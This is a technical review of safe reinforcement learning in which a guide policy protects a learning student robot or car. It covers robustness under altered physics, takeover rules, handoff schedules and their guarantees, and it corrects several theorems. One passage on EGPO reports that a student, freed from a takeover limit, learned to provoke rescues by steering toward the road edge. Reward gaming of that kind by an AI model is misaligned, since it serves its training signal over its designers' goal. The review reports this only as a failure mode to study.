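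The data can't show that noise of about 0.25 is best for easy tasks. Zubia and colleagues warn that the figures are "the expected costs of one batch of guides", so they measure how robust those particular guides are, not the effect of α. Another training run at the same noise level might produce a very different guide. The entropy results suggest how large such differences can be. In the one-hazard task, the worst-case cost was 147.4 with an entropy weight of zero and 805.1 for the guide with zero action noise. If both figures describe an unhardened guide, the gap comes from something other than hardening.

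The results are also weaker than the drop from 805.1 to 3.2 suggests, because only two of the 21 guides in the table stayed within budget in every combination, both in the one-hazard task. In the two harder tasks, every guide that Zubia and colleagues list exceeded the budget even on average over the 64 combinations, whichever way they hardened it. A few bad combinations can raise the average above the budget, so a guide could still be safe for most masses and frictions, but none of these guides meets the premise of the theorem over the whole grid.

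Adversarial noise did no better overall. In the one-hazard task, the best guide trained with it had a worst-case cost of 38.5, at a noise strength of 0.29, and the worst had 880.4, at 0.06. Engineers will probably find the grid more useful for testing a guide than for deciding how to train one. Running a finished guide under altered physics takes little compute, harms nobody, and can reveal that the guide fails when the robot is heavier than expected.

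### Robust guides with poor jump-starts

A guide that is robust by itself can still work poorly with a student. Zubia and colleagues measured the safety jump-start, which is the relative change in first-episode cost compared with learning from scratch. Negative values are better. They tested the same 64 combinations in the target tasks with two kinds of student. One chose its actions with some randomness, while the other was deterministic and needed heavy noise added to its actions to avoid getting stuck.

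Every guide tested with the random student made the first episode worse in at least one combination of mass and friction. The guide trained with noise of 0.29 in the one-hazard task had a worst-case cost of 3.2 on its own, but it gave the random student a jump-start of +195.0% in the worst combination and −18.8% on average over all combinations. The guide with an entropy weight of zero was far less robust alone, with a worst-case cost of 147.4, but its worst jump-start was better, at +44.9%. With the deterministic student, nearly all the jump-starts were negative (an improvement) even in the worst combination.

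Part of the explanation may be that the student controls the robot until something unsafe happens, so the guide takes over from positions it did not choose. The measure may also exaggerate the damage. The jump-start score counts any cost within the budget of 5 as 5. If a robot learning from scratch stays within that budget, a score of +195% means a cost of about 15 with the guide. That exceeds the budget, but it is small compared with the costs of several hundred in the table.

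It is also somewhat unclear which takeover rule produced these figures. In the conference paper, the guide keeps control for the rest of the episode after the first unsafe step. An earlier version, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen), gave the guide control only while the current step was unsafe. Both versions report the same jump-start figures.

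### A full training run in difficult physics

Zubia and colleagues then trained students to completion in the five-hazard task, with the robot at 1.5 times its nominal mass and half its nominal friction. A heavy robot on a slippery floor is slow to turn and stop, and this combination looked the hardest when they averaged their guides' costs. They compared the guide made robust with noise of 0.29, a guide trained by Yang and colleagues' method, and learning from scratch.

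With the hardened guide, the safety jump-start was close to −100%, and Zubia and colleagues conclude that the behaviour policy was safe from the start. The early reward was also much higher than with the ordinary guide.

The result is encouraging, but it covers one hardened guide in one combination out of 64. The same guide had a worst-case jump-start of +86.2% with the random student elsewhere on the grid. The two results are compatible, because the jump-start is measured relative to learning from scratch. Where the physics is hardest, a robot without a guide probably does very badly, so a guide can help the most. In an easier combination, using the same guide can be worse than learning from scratch. An engineer who doesn't know the real mass and friction can't tell which case applies.

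### Penalising what the simulator does not know

Hardening by action noise does not require any knowledge of how the real system might differ. If engineers have a rough idea of the possible differences, they can use domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many simulators with different physical parameters. The usual version keeps the average cost over these simulators within the budget. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, argue that this can underestimate the real cost, because a policy can be safe on average and unsafe in the one system it has to work in. They prove the following bound:

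real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average prediction error

The prediction error is the distance between the simulator's next state and the real system's. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. If γ = 0.99, L = 10 per metre and the prediction error is 1 millimetre per step, the extra term is 99 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.99, so a policy with a real budget of 8 must keep its simulated cost below about 7. With an error of 1 centimetre, the extra term is 9.9, which is more than the whole budget, so the bound can't certify any policy.

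The true prediction error is unknown before deployment, so the method, called SPiDR, estimates it from disagreement between simulators:

1. The policy chooses an action in one of the randomised simulators.
2. The program carries out the same action from the same state in several other simulators with different parameters.
3. It computes the variance of the resulting next states and adds up the variance over all components of the state.
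4. It multiplies the sum by a constant λ, adds the result to the cost of that step, and trains the policy on the increased cost with any algorithm for constrained problems.

A robot dog that lands awkwardly may recover in one simulator and fall over in another, so the penalty keeps the policy away from awkward landings. By the theorem, a policy that meets the budget with a large enough penalty also meets it in the real system. The penalty needed depends on L and on the true prediction error, so engineers have to choose λ by experiment. Errors that all the simulators share can also go undetected, because the penalty relies on disagreement. If every simulator leaves out a delay in the motors, they will all agree on the wrong next state.

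The physical experiments are the strongest part of the evidence. SPiDR's policies met the safety constraint on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, without any training on the real machines. Each policy was tested in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but violated it on both machines. On the car, SPiDR's policies also performed the task better, because they drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, they completed every trial without falling, while the policies of RAMU, another method for robust safety, followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed that gap.

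SPiDR kept to the constraint in all six simulated tasks. One task used a race car whose training simulator lacked effects present in the test environment, so the disagreement penalty can help even when the simulators share errors. As and colleagues varied the number of simulators per step in three tasks, and eight were enough to keep the policies safe in all three.

SPiDR trains its policy on a known reward, so there is no student. The same penalty could be added to the cost signal of a reward-free guide, but neither As and colleagues nor Zubia and colleagues try this. It might keep the guide from exploring widely, since As and colleagues note that an agent may avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

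### Wider margins and tests before deployment

A simpler precaution is to make the obstacles larger during training. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) recommends this after moving a drone's policy, with no further training, to a more realistic simulator. Over 100 flight paths, the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. A margin of about 10 centimetres would have covered every case. The same policy then flew a physical drone through ten of the 100 test cases with no intrusions. This is weak evidence of safety, because a drone that strayed into an obstacle on one flight in four would have about a 6% chance of completing ten flights without an intrusion.

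Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the policy being deployed. Their method, Dejavu, tests that policy beforehand. It requires a baseline policy that already operates safely in the real system. Dejavu reweights each cost in the baseline's recorded episodes by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. If the baseline braked with probability 0.5 and the new policy would have done so with probability 0.25, a cost at that step counts half as much. Over several steps, Dejavu multiplies these ratios together.

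The program uses the reweighted costs to compute an upper bound on the new policy's average cost. Engineers deploy the policy only if the bound is below the limit. The bound remains valid however often they check it, so they can stop collecting data as soon as the policy passes. A poor simulator increases the amount of data the test needs but does not weaken the guarantee. Dejavu covers an unlimited series of updates by dividing the total allowed probability of a mistake among them in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

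Because the ratios multiply at every step, they limit how far the new policy can differ from the baseline. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the baseline to take each recorded action, the weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. Tangri and Calliess assume a known ceiling on these weights and clip any that exceed it. If the assumption is wrong, clipping makes the new policy look safer than it is. They therefore suggest training the new policy to stay close to the baseline, which also reduces the data required.

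The test is hard to use for a first guide because it needs a baseline that is already safe on the real system, which is what the guide is supposed to provide. A motionless baseline would not help, since its records don't show what happens when the robot moves. The test is better suited to replacing a working guide with an improved one. It also covers only the average cost from the baseline's starting positions, so a guide that passes could still be unsafe in the states where a student leaves it.

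## When the guide takes control

A takeover rule determines whether the student or the guide controls the robot at each step, and therefore the states in which the guide has to start. If the guide takes over only after a collision, it may start inside a hazard. If it takes over when a collision is predicted, it can start in clear space, but the prediction may be wrong.

Published rules rely on four kinds of evidence, and they differ in what engineers must have before training begins.

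| Evidence that triggers a takeover | What engineers need | When the guide acts |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe step has happened | A cost signal that works during the real task | One step after the unsafe step |
| The guide would rarely choose the student's action | A guide that already performs the target task well | Before the student's action takes effect |
| The student's action would lose too much reward | The task's reward, and data from the guide in the target task | Before the student's action takes effect |
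| A critic predicts an unsafe step | Recorded examples of unsafe steps | Ideally several steps before the danger |

### After the first unsafe step

Under SaGui's adaptive rule, which Yang and colleagues call control-switch, the student acts until the first unsafe step, and the guide acts for the rest of the episode. The rule uses only the cost signal, so it works with a guide that has no information about the goal. A physical robot needs a way to detect an unsafe step as it happens, such as a bumper that registers contact.

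The rule limits the cost of an episode. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the guide's expected future cost from any state is at most d_g.

1. If the student finishes the episode without an unsafe step, the cost is zero.
2. Otherwise, the student's part of the episode costs exactly 1, because the student loses control straight after its first unsafe step.
3. The guide's part adds at most d_g on average, whatever state the student leaves it in.

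If p is the probability that the student takes an unsafe step during the episode, then

expected episode cost ≤ p × (1 + d_g) ≤ 1 + d_g.

Discounting can only lower this total. To stay within a target budget d, engineers should therefore train the guide to a budget of d − 1. For the three navigation tasks, that means 4, 7 and 24 instead of 5, 8 and 25. Yang and colleagues list a single budget for each task. If they trained the guide to that same budget, the extra step puts the limit 20% above the budget in the Static task and 4% above it in the Dynamic task.

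Yang and colleagues make no allowance for the extra step. They argue that the guide keeps the expected total within d even when the first step is unsafe, because they train it to keep Qᶜ(s, a) within d, and Qᶜ(s, a) includes the cost of the action a. But that training covers only actions the guide would choose, and the student chose the unsafe action. If Qᶜ were within d for every action, as their theorem requires, it would already count the student's unsafe step and the allowance would be unnecessary.

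The limit matters most when p is large. An untrained student may take an unsafe step in nearly every episode, so the expected cost can come close to 1 + d_g. Later in training, if the student takes an unsafe step in one episode out of five and d_g is 5, the expected cost is at most 1.2.

This rule can't be used where a single unsafe step is catastrophic. Suppose the unsafe event is a fall down a stairwell and the budget is one fall per 1,000 episodes, so d = 0.001. The guide's budget would have to be d − 1, which is negative. Even a perfect guide, with d_g = 0, leaves an expected cost of p, so the student would have to meet the budget without help. If the fall also ends the episode, the guide never acts, and the student learns as it would without one.

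Control-switch suits costs that build up over many steps. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard, and without a guide it can accumulate a cost of several hundred in an episode. Control-switch is meant to prevent most of that cost, since the student is responsible only for the first unsafe step.

### A cost that rises before the crash

Engineers can make the same rule act earlier by defining a cost that rises gradually as danger approaches. Huang and colleagues do this for lane changes on a highway. Their cost depends on time headway, the time the car would need at its current speed to cover the gap to another vehicle. The cost is zero at a headway of 1.2 seconds or more and rises linearly towards 1 as the gap closes. At 30 metres per second, the cost is zero at a gap of 36 metres, 0.25 at 27 metres and 0.5 at 18 metres.

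When the cost passes a threshold that adapts during training, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The guide can now act before a collision, although the trigger is still a cost that the car has already incurred.

The warning can miss a danger because time headway depends on the car's own speed and not on the speed of the vehicle ahead. At 30 metres per second, the formula gives zero cost for a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead, although a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. The formula is more reasonable in flowing traffic, where vehicles travel at similar speeds.

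Huang and colleagues' method raised average speed by 6.9% and cut the crash ratio by 75% compared with a standard algorithm that uses a safety multiplier but no guide. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the takeover rule, because the method also changes the student's reward and the weight of the guide's data. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined policy's reward can differ from the guide's, but they say their analysis doesn't show that the policy meets the cost constraint.

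### When the guide would rarely choose the student's action

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents EGPO, a method that uses an expert at driving as the guide and checks the student's action before the car carries it out.

1. The student proposes an action.
2. The program calculates the probability that the expert would choose that action.
3. If the probability is at least η, the car carries out the student's action. Otherwise it carries out an action drawn from the expert's policy.
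4. At the next step the program repeats the check, so a takeover can last for a single step.

Suppose η is 0.05 and, in some state, the expert brakes with probability 0.70, eases off with probability 0.26 and accelerates with probability 0.04. If the student proposes to accelerate, the expert's action replaces it. The student may ease off, even though the expert would usually brake.

The check limits danger because an expert that is nearly always safe gives unsafe actions very little probability. Suppose the expert's unsafe actions have a total probability of at most 0.01 in every state. With a finite list of actions, no unsafe action can then reach a probability of 0.05, so none can pass the check. Steering and throttle vary continuously, which means that the expert assigns a probability density instead, and some unsafe actions can slip through. Peng and colleagues prove that

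expected unsafe steps ≤ (ε / (1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ)),

where ε is the expert's highest probability of an unsafe action in any state, and K is the size of the largest set of actions that the check accepts. The left side is a discounted count. Take ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1. The expert alone would take at most 0.1 unsafe steps by this count, while the limit for the expert and student together is 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12. The limit is too loose to certify a car, but it shows that a safer expert or a stricter η reduces the risk.

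### The expert that EGPO needs

The theorem requires the expert to be safe in every state, including those the student leads it into. The expert must also know the task, because the check triggers a takeover for any action the expert would rarely choose. Peng and colleagues trained their expert on the driving task with a constrained algorithm, in batches of 160,000 steps. They doubled the cost and added penalties for dangerous actions.

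A guide like SaGui's would be a poor substitute. Its training rewards it for spreading its choices widely, so a low probability is weak evidence that an action is dangerous. In the extreme case, if a guide chose evenly among 25 actions, each would have a probability of 0.04. A threshold η of 0.05 would reject all of them, and a threshold of 0.03 would accept all of them.

The driving tests used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads, traffic and obstacles. In 100 training scenes, the car had to reach a destination, and each crash added 1 to the episode's cost. Over about 200,000 training steps, or 11 hours of driving, EGPO kept the cost per episode close to zero, lower than the expert's. When tested alone, the student drove nearly as well as the expert. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

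Peng and colleagues repeated the training with two weaker, earlier versions of the expert, which completed 60% and 30% of test drives. With a better expert, training cost was lower and the student earned more reward. They suspect that an immature expert takes over erratically and disrupts the student's exploration.

Peng and colleagues also tried a hand-written trigger, which gave the expert control whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The student trained this way succeeded in 57% of test drives, compared with 85% for the student trained with the probability check. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation.

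EGPO can also fail because the student benefits from being rescued. The car continues to earn reward while the expert drives, so a student that provokes takeovers can look successful during training. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on takeovers, the student learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road and failed every test. EGPO normally prevents this by limiting the number of takeovers with a separate budget and a multiplier that works like the safety multiplier. The incentive should be weaker with SaGui's guide, which has no information about the goal and therefore earns little of the task's reward.

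In a preliminary experiment, a person replaced the expert on a single training map and took over whenever they judged it necessary. The student reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, while SAC-λ needed 185,000 steps for a similar result. The person controlled only a small part of those 15,000 steps but had to watch all of them.

Yang and colleagues compared SaGui with an altered version of EGPO in which the expert takes over once the student begins to act unsafely and keeps control until the end of the episode. They also removed the limit on takeovers. Their results therefore can't show whether EGPO's original probability check is a better trigger than waiting for an unsafe step.

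### When the student's action would lose too much reward

A student that may only do what its guide would do can't learn anything better. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a car behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but the cautious guide would keep following. A rule that compares their actions gives the guide control every time, so the car never overtakes.

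Their method, teacher-student shared control or TS2C, compares expected returns instead. Let V(s) be the expected return if the guide controls the car from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the car first takes the student's action a and the guide controls it afterwards. The guide takes over if

V(s) − average Q(s, a) > ε,

where the average is over the actions the student might choose. Suppose that ε is 1 and that the guide expects a return of 50. If pulling out to overtake leads to an expected return of 49.6, the student keeps control. If swerving towards a barrier leads to an expected return of 20, the guide takes over.

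This rule limits how much worse the combined policy can be than the guide alone. When the guide acts, nothing is lost compared with the guide's own return. When the student acts, the expected loss is at most ε. Adding the discounted losses over the whole episode gives

return of combined policy ≥ return of guide − (1 − w) × ε / (1 − γ),

where w is the guide's share of control. Xue and colleagues prove a limit of this form, in which w gives more weight to states where the two policies differ more. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.2, the combined policy can lose at most 8. The limit applies only to losses, so the student is free to do better than the guide.

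Xue and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the return when takeovers depend on comparing actions, and they conclude that a weak guide holds the student back. The limit is too loose to support this conclusion by itself. It is the guide's return plus a term with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000, while the largest possible discounted return is 100 if no step earns more than 1. The limit is therefore higher than any return the car could earn, unless the guide is almost always in control or nearly deterministic.

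The experiments are better evidence. Xue and colleagues took guides of high, medium and low ability from different stages of training and used each one to train students in MetaDrive, with four random seeds. TS2C's students reached their final performance within 200,000 steps whatever the guide's ability, while the medium and low guides clearly held back students trained with EGPO. TS2C also had a lower training cost than EGPO. The guide's share of control fell quickly under TS2C but stayed high under EGPO.

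The same pattern held against Importance Advising, an older method in which the guide takes over in states where the choice of action strongly affects the return. On three simulated control tasks outside driving, TS2C did better than soft actor-critic without a guide. EGPO did best on the pendulum-balancing task but struggled on the other two, hopping and walking.

### What the value comparison requires

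TS2C needs the task's reward to calculate its estimates, so the rule can't use a guide trained only on cost. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest substitute rewards that a program could generate without the task. The estimates also need data, which the guide collects at the start by driving with random noise added to its actions. In a target task where unsafe steps are counted, any collisions during this warm-up count too.

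The estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so TS2C trains several critics that start from different random weights. The guide also takes over when the critics' estimates disagree too much. As with SPiDR's simulators, this check misses errors that all the critics share.

A weak guide still limits the student, because Q(s, a) estimates the return if the guide controls the car after the student's action. If the guide can't finish overtaking another car or drop back safely, the estimated return halfway through overtaking is low, and the guide takes over. The student can therefore surpass the guide only through states that the guide can handle reasonably well.

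Cost enters the calculation as a penalty on the reward, at a fixed price k per unit. Xue and colleagues show that the combined policy's cost can exceed the guide's by

(1 − w) × ε / (k(1 − γ)) + (extra reward compared with the guide) / k.

With a cost weight of 5 and the numbers above, the first term is 8/5 = 1.6. If the student earns 20 more reward than the guide, the second term allows 4 more units of cost. A student that earns more reward is therefore allowed to be less safe. A cost budget d, by contrast, stays the same however much reward the agent earns.

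### When a critic predicts danger

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, base takeovers on a safety critic, which estimates the probability that the robot will violate a constraint in the future. For each state and proposed action, the critic learns to predict

risk now = c + (1 − c) × γᵣ × expected risk at the next step,

where c is 1 if the current state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The factor γᵣ is a separate discount for risk. Episodes end at the first unsafe state, so the total can be read as a discounted probability.

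The discount partly determines how early the guide acts. Suppose the robot is certain to hit a wall in n steps, so the risk is γᵣⁿ, and the guide takes over when the risk exceeds 0.3. The guide then takes over 11 steps before the collision if γᵣ = 0.9 (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31), but only 5 steps before if γᵣ = 0.8 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A lower threshold makes the guide take over earlier, but also more often in safe states.

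Recovery RL trains two policies. The task policy, which corresponds to the student, maximises reward and ignores cost. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that lower the predicted risk. At every step the critic estimates the risk of the student's proposed action, and the program uses the recovery policy's action instead if that risk is too high.

After a takeover, the program stores the outcome with the action the student proposed, even though the robot carried out the guide's action. Otherwise the student would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep repeating it. With this substitution, the student learns, for example, that proposing to drive into a wall results in moving away from it.

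The critic and the recovery policy need examples of violations before the student starts. Engineers can collect these under supervision or reuse records from other tasks, and the examples don't have to show the task being completed. The critic and the policy continue to learn during the real task, but they may not protect against dangers missing from the data. If the examples include collisions with walls but no falls down stairs, nothing in them would lead the critic to predict a high risk near a staircase.

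Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, including moving objects without knocking over their neighbours and navigating from camera images. They report that Recovery RL traded off violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. These numbers combine safety with performance, so a threefold gain could come from fewer violations, more successes or both.

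A safety critic can also be used without takeovers. According to Thananjeyan and colleagues, *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses one to train a single policy, with a multiplier that limits the predicted probability of a violation. The critic influences which actions the policy learns to prefer, but no second policy steps in if it proposes a dangerous one. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that using separate policies for the task and for safety makes it easier to balance performance and safety.

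SaGui could supply a critic of this kind. Training the guide already produces an estimate of its future cost, Qᶜ(s, a), and the state mapping would let a program apply that estimate to the actions the student proposes in the target task. The guide could then take over before the first unsafe step. The estimates might be poor for actions the guide rarely tried, and any errors in the simulator's physics would carry over into them. Yang and colleagues suggest combining their guide with recovery and shielding methods but leave this to future work.

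### States from which no guide can recover

A takeover helps only if the guide still has a safe action. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a wall that it can't steer around, it will hit the wall whichever policy is in control.

The 1 + d_g limit assumes that the guide's expected future cost is at most d_g from every state, which is false for these states. They also violate EGPO's assumption that the expert is unlikely to act unsafely in any state. A predictive rule can avoid them only if it acts while the robot still has room to stop, and the room it needs depends on the physics. On a floor where the robot can brake only half as hard, it needs 4 metres to stop, so a trigger tuned in the simulator to act at 2.5 metres would be too late.

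Zubia and colleagues ran into this problem with a deterministic student, which always chooses the same action in the same state. They found it was much more likely to reach unrecoverable states because it kept selecting the same actions, and they describe the control-switch rule as completely ineffective in that situation. An untrained student that applies full throttle in every state gains so much speed that the guide can't stop it before it hits something. A student that acts randomly gains less speed, so although its randomness slows exploration, it also keeps the robot in states where the guide can help.

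To address this, they used the same kind of blend as when hardening guides, but with 75% random noise and 25% student action. Even a full-throttle command could then become a gentle push backwards.

This noisy student is the deterministic student that gained from nearly every guide in the jump-start tests. In the one-hazard task, with guides made robust by random noise, its worst jump-start over the 64 combinations of mass and friction ranged from −49% to −71%, depending on the guide, while the random student's ranged from +47% to +264%.

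The cost of learning from scratch can differ between the two algorithms, so the gap doesn't prove that heavy noise is safer than a random policy. A guide can reduce cost more when the student would otherwise keep driving into hazards. Zubia and colleagues also don't report jump-starts for a deterministic student without the noise, so the size of the noise's effect is unknown.

### One step or the rest of the episode

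SaGui and Huang and colleagues' method leave the guide in control until the episode ends. EGPO, TS2C and Recovery RL check every step, so control can return to the student immediately. This choice affects safety and what the student can practise.

Keeping the guide in control for the rest of the episode makes the cost easy to limit, because the student can create an unsafe situation only once. But it also gives the student less practice. If the first unsafe step comes at step 40 of a 1,000-step episode, the guide controls the remaining 960 steps. The student may rarely reach the later parts of the task until it has learned to get through the earlier parts safely.

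Single-step takeovers give the student more practice near danger. But if the guide takes over only after an unsafe step, the student could steer back into the hazard as soon as it regains control. In the worst case, half the steps of a 1,000-step episode are unsafe even if all the guide's steps are safe.

A trigger that predicts future cost can still let small costs add up past the budget. Suppose the budget is 5, and a program accepts any action after which the guide could keep the expected future cost within it. A student that scrapes along a wall incurs a cost of 1 per step, but the guide could stop the scraping at any time, so the predicted cost is only 1 and the program accepts every action. After 1,000 steps the total is 1,000. To prevent this, the program would have to add the cost already incurred to the predicted cost and compare the sum with the budget. Recovery RL avoids the problem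 because its episodes end at the first violation. TS2C avoids it when the weight on cost is high enough, because each scrape then loses more than ε in value and triggers a takeover.

As a compromise, the guide can bring the robot to a safe state and then return control. Peng and colleagues note that two earlier methods with human experts, HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning, work this way. If an unsafe step triggers each takeover, the earlier limit applies to each one separately, so the expected cost of an episode with up to n takeovers is at most n × (1 + d_g). A target budget of 25 and a guide with d_g = 4 would allow five takeovers, after which the guide would have to keep control until the end of the episode.

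## How control passes from guide to student

Under control-switch, the guide takes over less often as the student takes fewer unsafe steps, so the handoff needs no schedule. Other methods set the pace of the handoff directly. Passing control too early causes an unprepared student to exceed the budget, while passing it too late leaves the student with little experience of its own actions to learn from.

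### A schedule fixed in advance

SaGui's other variant, linear decay, does not depend on the student's behaviour. Yang and colleagues initially set two probabilities to 1. P is the probability that the guide acts, and M is the probability that the two policies alternate within an episode.

1. Before each episode, the program chooses with probability M to mix the policies step by step. Otherwise one policy controls the whole episode.
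2. In a mixed episode, the program picks the guide with probability P at every step. In an unmixed one, it makes that choice once, at the start.
3. After each iteration, P and M both fall by the same small amount, which depends on the planned length of training.

Halfway through training, P and M are both 0.5. Half of the episodes are then mixed, the guide alone controls a quarter, and the student alone controls a quarter. In the student's episodes, the guide never steps in.

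This is risky because the schedule advances whether or not the student's cost has fallen enough. Suppose the budget is 8, and episodes cost 5 on average with the guide and 100 with a student that hasn't yet learned to avoid hazards. At the halfway point, the student's own episodes add 0.25 × 100 = 25 to the average cost, more than three times the budget. Even if the mixed episodes cost no more than the guide's, the student must have reduced its cost to 17 by then to stay within the budget, since 0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.

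In the experiments, linear decay failed to keep the behaviour policy safe in the Semi-Dynamic and Dynamic tasks. It also produced worse students than control-switch, especially in those two tasks. Yang and colleagues infer that these students lacked data from their own actions early in training. The arithmetic supports this. Over the first half of training, the guide chooses three-quarters of all actions on average, and the student's choices in mixed episodes are mostly isolated. When the guide's share is 0.9, the student has a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling the next five steps in a row. The student's critics therefore get almost no data on what happens when the robot follows the student's policy for more than a few steps.

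Control-switch lets the student start every episode. It also stores the two policies' steps in separate buffers and draws 75% of each training batch from the student's buffer. Yang and colleagues describe the separate buffers only for control-switch, so some of its advantage may come from how it selects data rather than from which policy controls the robot.

### Only the guide, or only the student

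Yang and colleagues also tested the two extremes in the Static task. Data collection was safe when the guide chose every action, but the student didn't learn a safe optimal policy. A student that chose every action itself eventually became about as safe and capable as one trained with control-switch, but it exceeded the budget early in training.

The guide-only result occurs because the student's reward critic can overestimate the value of actions that the guide never takes. No step in the real task corrects these errors, so the student's policy shifts towards those actions. Correcting the errors requires the student to choose some of the actions itself.

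The student-only runs kept SaGui's bonus for imitating the guide, so imitation alone was enough to make the student safe eventually, but not at the start of training. Because both tests used the easiest of the three tasks, they don't show whether imitation alone would be enough in a more crowded layout.

### Shortening the guide's part as results hold up

A schedule can also depend on evidence that the student is ready. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) have the guide act for the first h steps of each H-step episode and the student for the rest.

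1. At first h equals H, or nearly so, and the student acts only at the very end.
2. The student trains on the data from these episodes.
3. The program measures the performance of the combination. When it reaches a threshold, h drops to the next value in a list.
4. The cycle repeats until the student acts from the first step.

The student learns the end of the task first. In a maze, the guide initially brings the student close to the exit, so the student has to find only the last few turns. Later the guide hands over control further from the exit, and the student has to reach a place from which it can already find the way out.

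Copying the guide into the student and continuing training can lower performance. When Uchendu and colleagues tried this with an actor-critic algorithm whose critic started untrained, the critic's arbitrary estimates gave the actor a poor training signal, and the actor lost the good policy it had started with.

They also prove that the method can learn with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with H, while simple random exploration can need exponentially many. The proof assumes that, at each step, the best policy is at most C times as likely as the guide to be in any given state, so the guide must visit every state that the best policy visits. For a finite set of states, the student's shortfall in reward is then at most proportional to C/√T, where T is the amount of data.

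A guide like SaGui's, which explores without information about the goal, could have a large C. If the best policy is always in one particular spot at step 500 and the guide is there at that step 1% of the time, C is at least 100. Keeping the same bound then takes 10,000 times as much data as with C = 1. The method may actually need far less data, but the bound suggests it is suited to guides that already make progress on the task.

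In the experiments, the students often did much better than their guides. In a simulated grasping task with only 20 demonstrations, a policy that copied the demonstrations succeeded in 19% of attempts, and the jump-started student succeeded in 91%. In a large maze, with 100,000 recorded steps to train on beforehand, the method scored 36.3, while the same learning algorithm without it scored 2.6. With a million recorded steps, the scores were nearly equal, at 62.9 and 62.4. Uchendu and colleagues also used a guide trained to grasp any object to teach a student to grasp one particular object. This worked better than having no guide, but less well than using a guide trained for that object.

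Uchendu and colleagues measured scores and success rates but not costs or safety violations, and they warn that a poor guide could lead to harmful outcomes in robotics. The guide acts first and the student second, the reverse of control-switch, so no policy takes over if the student heads for a hazard after the handover. The schedule limits the damage only while the student controls few steps. If the budget is 25, each step adds at most 1 unit of cost and the guide uses up 5, the student can be unsafe in all of its last 20 steps without exceeding the budget. In a 1,000-step episode, this guarantee holds only if the handover happens at step 980 or later.

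Another version draws h at random for every episode. It learned more slowly at first but reached similar final performance, and Uchendu and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from good starting states rather than their order. The order matters more for a task with a cost budget, because if h is equally likely to take any value, an untrained student controls about half of all steps from the start of training.

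Engineers could add a safety condition, so that h shrinks only when the cost is also within budget. But the test would measure the student from the old handover point, and the next stage starts from a different one. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that each value of h gives a different distribution of starting states and warns that changing h can leave the current policy "unlearned". The riskiest episodes are therefore likely to be those just after h drops, which the test doesn't cover. Smaller reductions in h would lower this risk but lengthen training.

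### Learning the schedule from earlier students

In both kinds of schedule described so far, an engineer chooses the stages. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020), a program called the teacher learns them instead. The teacher can't do the task itself and never takes part in it. It has a fixed set of interventions, each consisting of a set of trigger states and a reset that moves the student to a safe state when it enters one of them. The paper's example of an intervention is training wheels on a bicycle, which protect a learner for a while but later hold the learner back.

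If each intervention's trigger states surround all the unsafe states, the student is rescued before it can reach one, so training is safe under any intervention. The teacher only has to decide which intervention to use and when to switch to another.

The student loses no reward when it is rescued, but a separate limit applies to the expected number of rescues. Suppose the real task allows failure in at most 10% of episodes and the interventions never fail. If the student needs at most 0.1 rescues per episode on average, it enters a state that triggers a rescue in at most 10% of episodes. Without the teacher, it can fail only in those episodes, so it meets the real task's limit.

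The teacher learns as follows:

1. It picks a sequence of interventions and two thresholds for each change, one for the student's return and one for how often the student breaks the limit on rescues. With a single change, that is four numbers.
2. A new student trains from scratch under this plan and moves to the next intervention when it passes both thresholds.
3. The teacher records how well the finished student does in the original task.
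4. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for expensive trials, uses the results so far to propose the next plan.

In a grid world with icy lakes, the teacher learned from 30 students. It could put a student back one step after a near miss or send it back to the start. Students who were always sent back to the start didn't explore enough to reach the goal. Those who were always put back one step found the goal but stopped improving, because the real task doesn't undo mistakes. The best plan put students back one step early in training and later sent them back to the start. This made the guidance stricter and more like the real task over time, which differs from reducing the guide's share of control.

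The second test was a simulated moon landing. The narrow intervention kept the lander in a tight funnel above the landing pad, and the wide one gave it more room.

| Plan | Successful landings, finished student | Failures, finished student | Average number of failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
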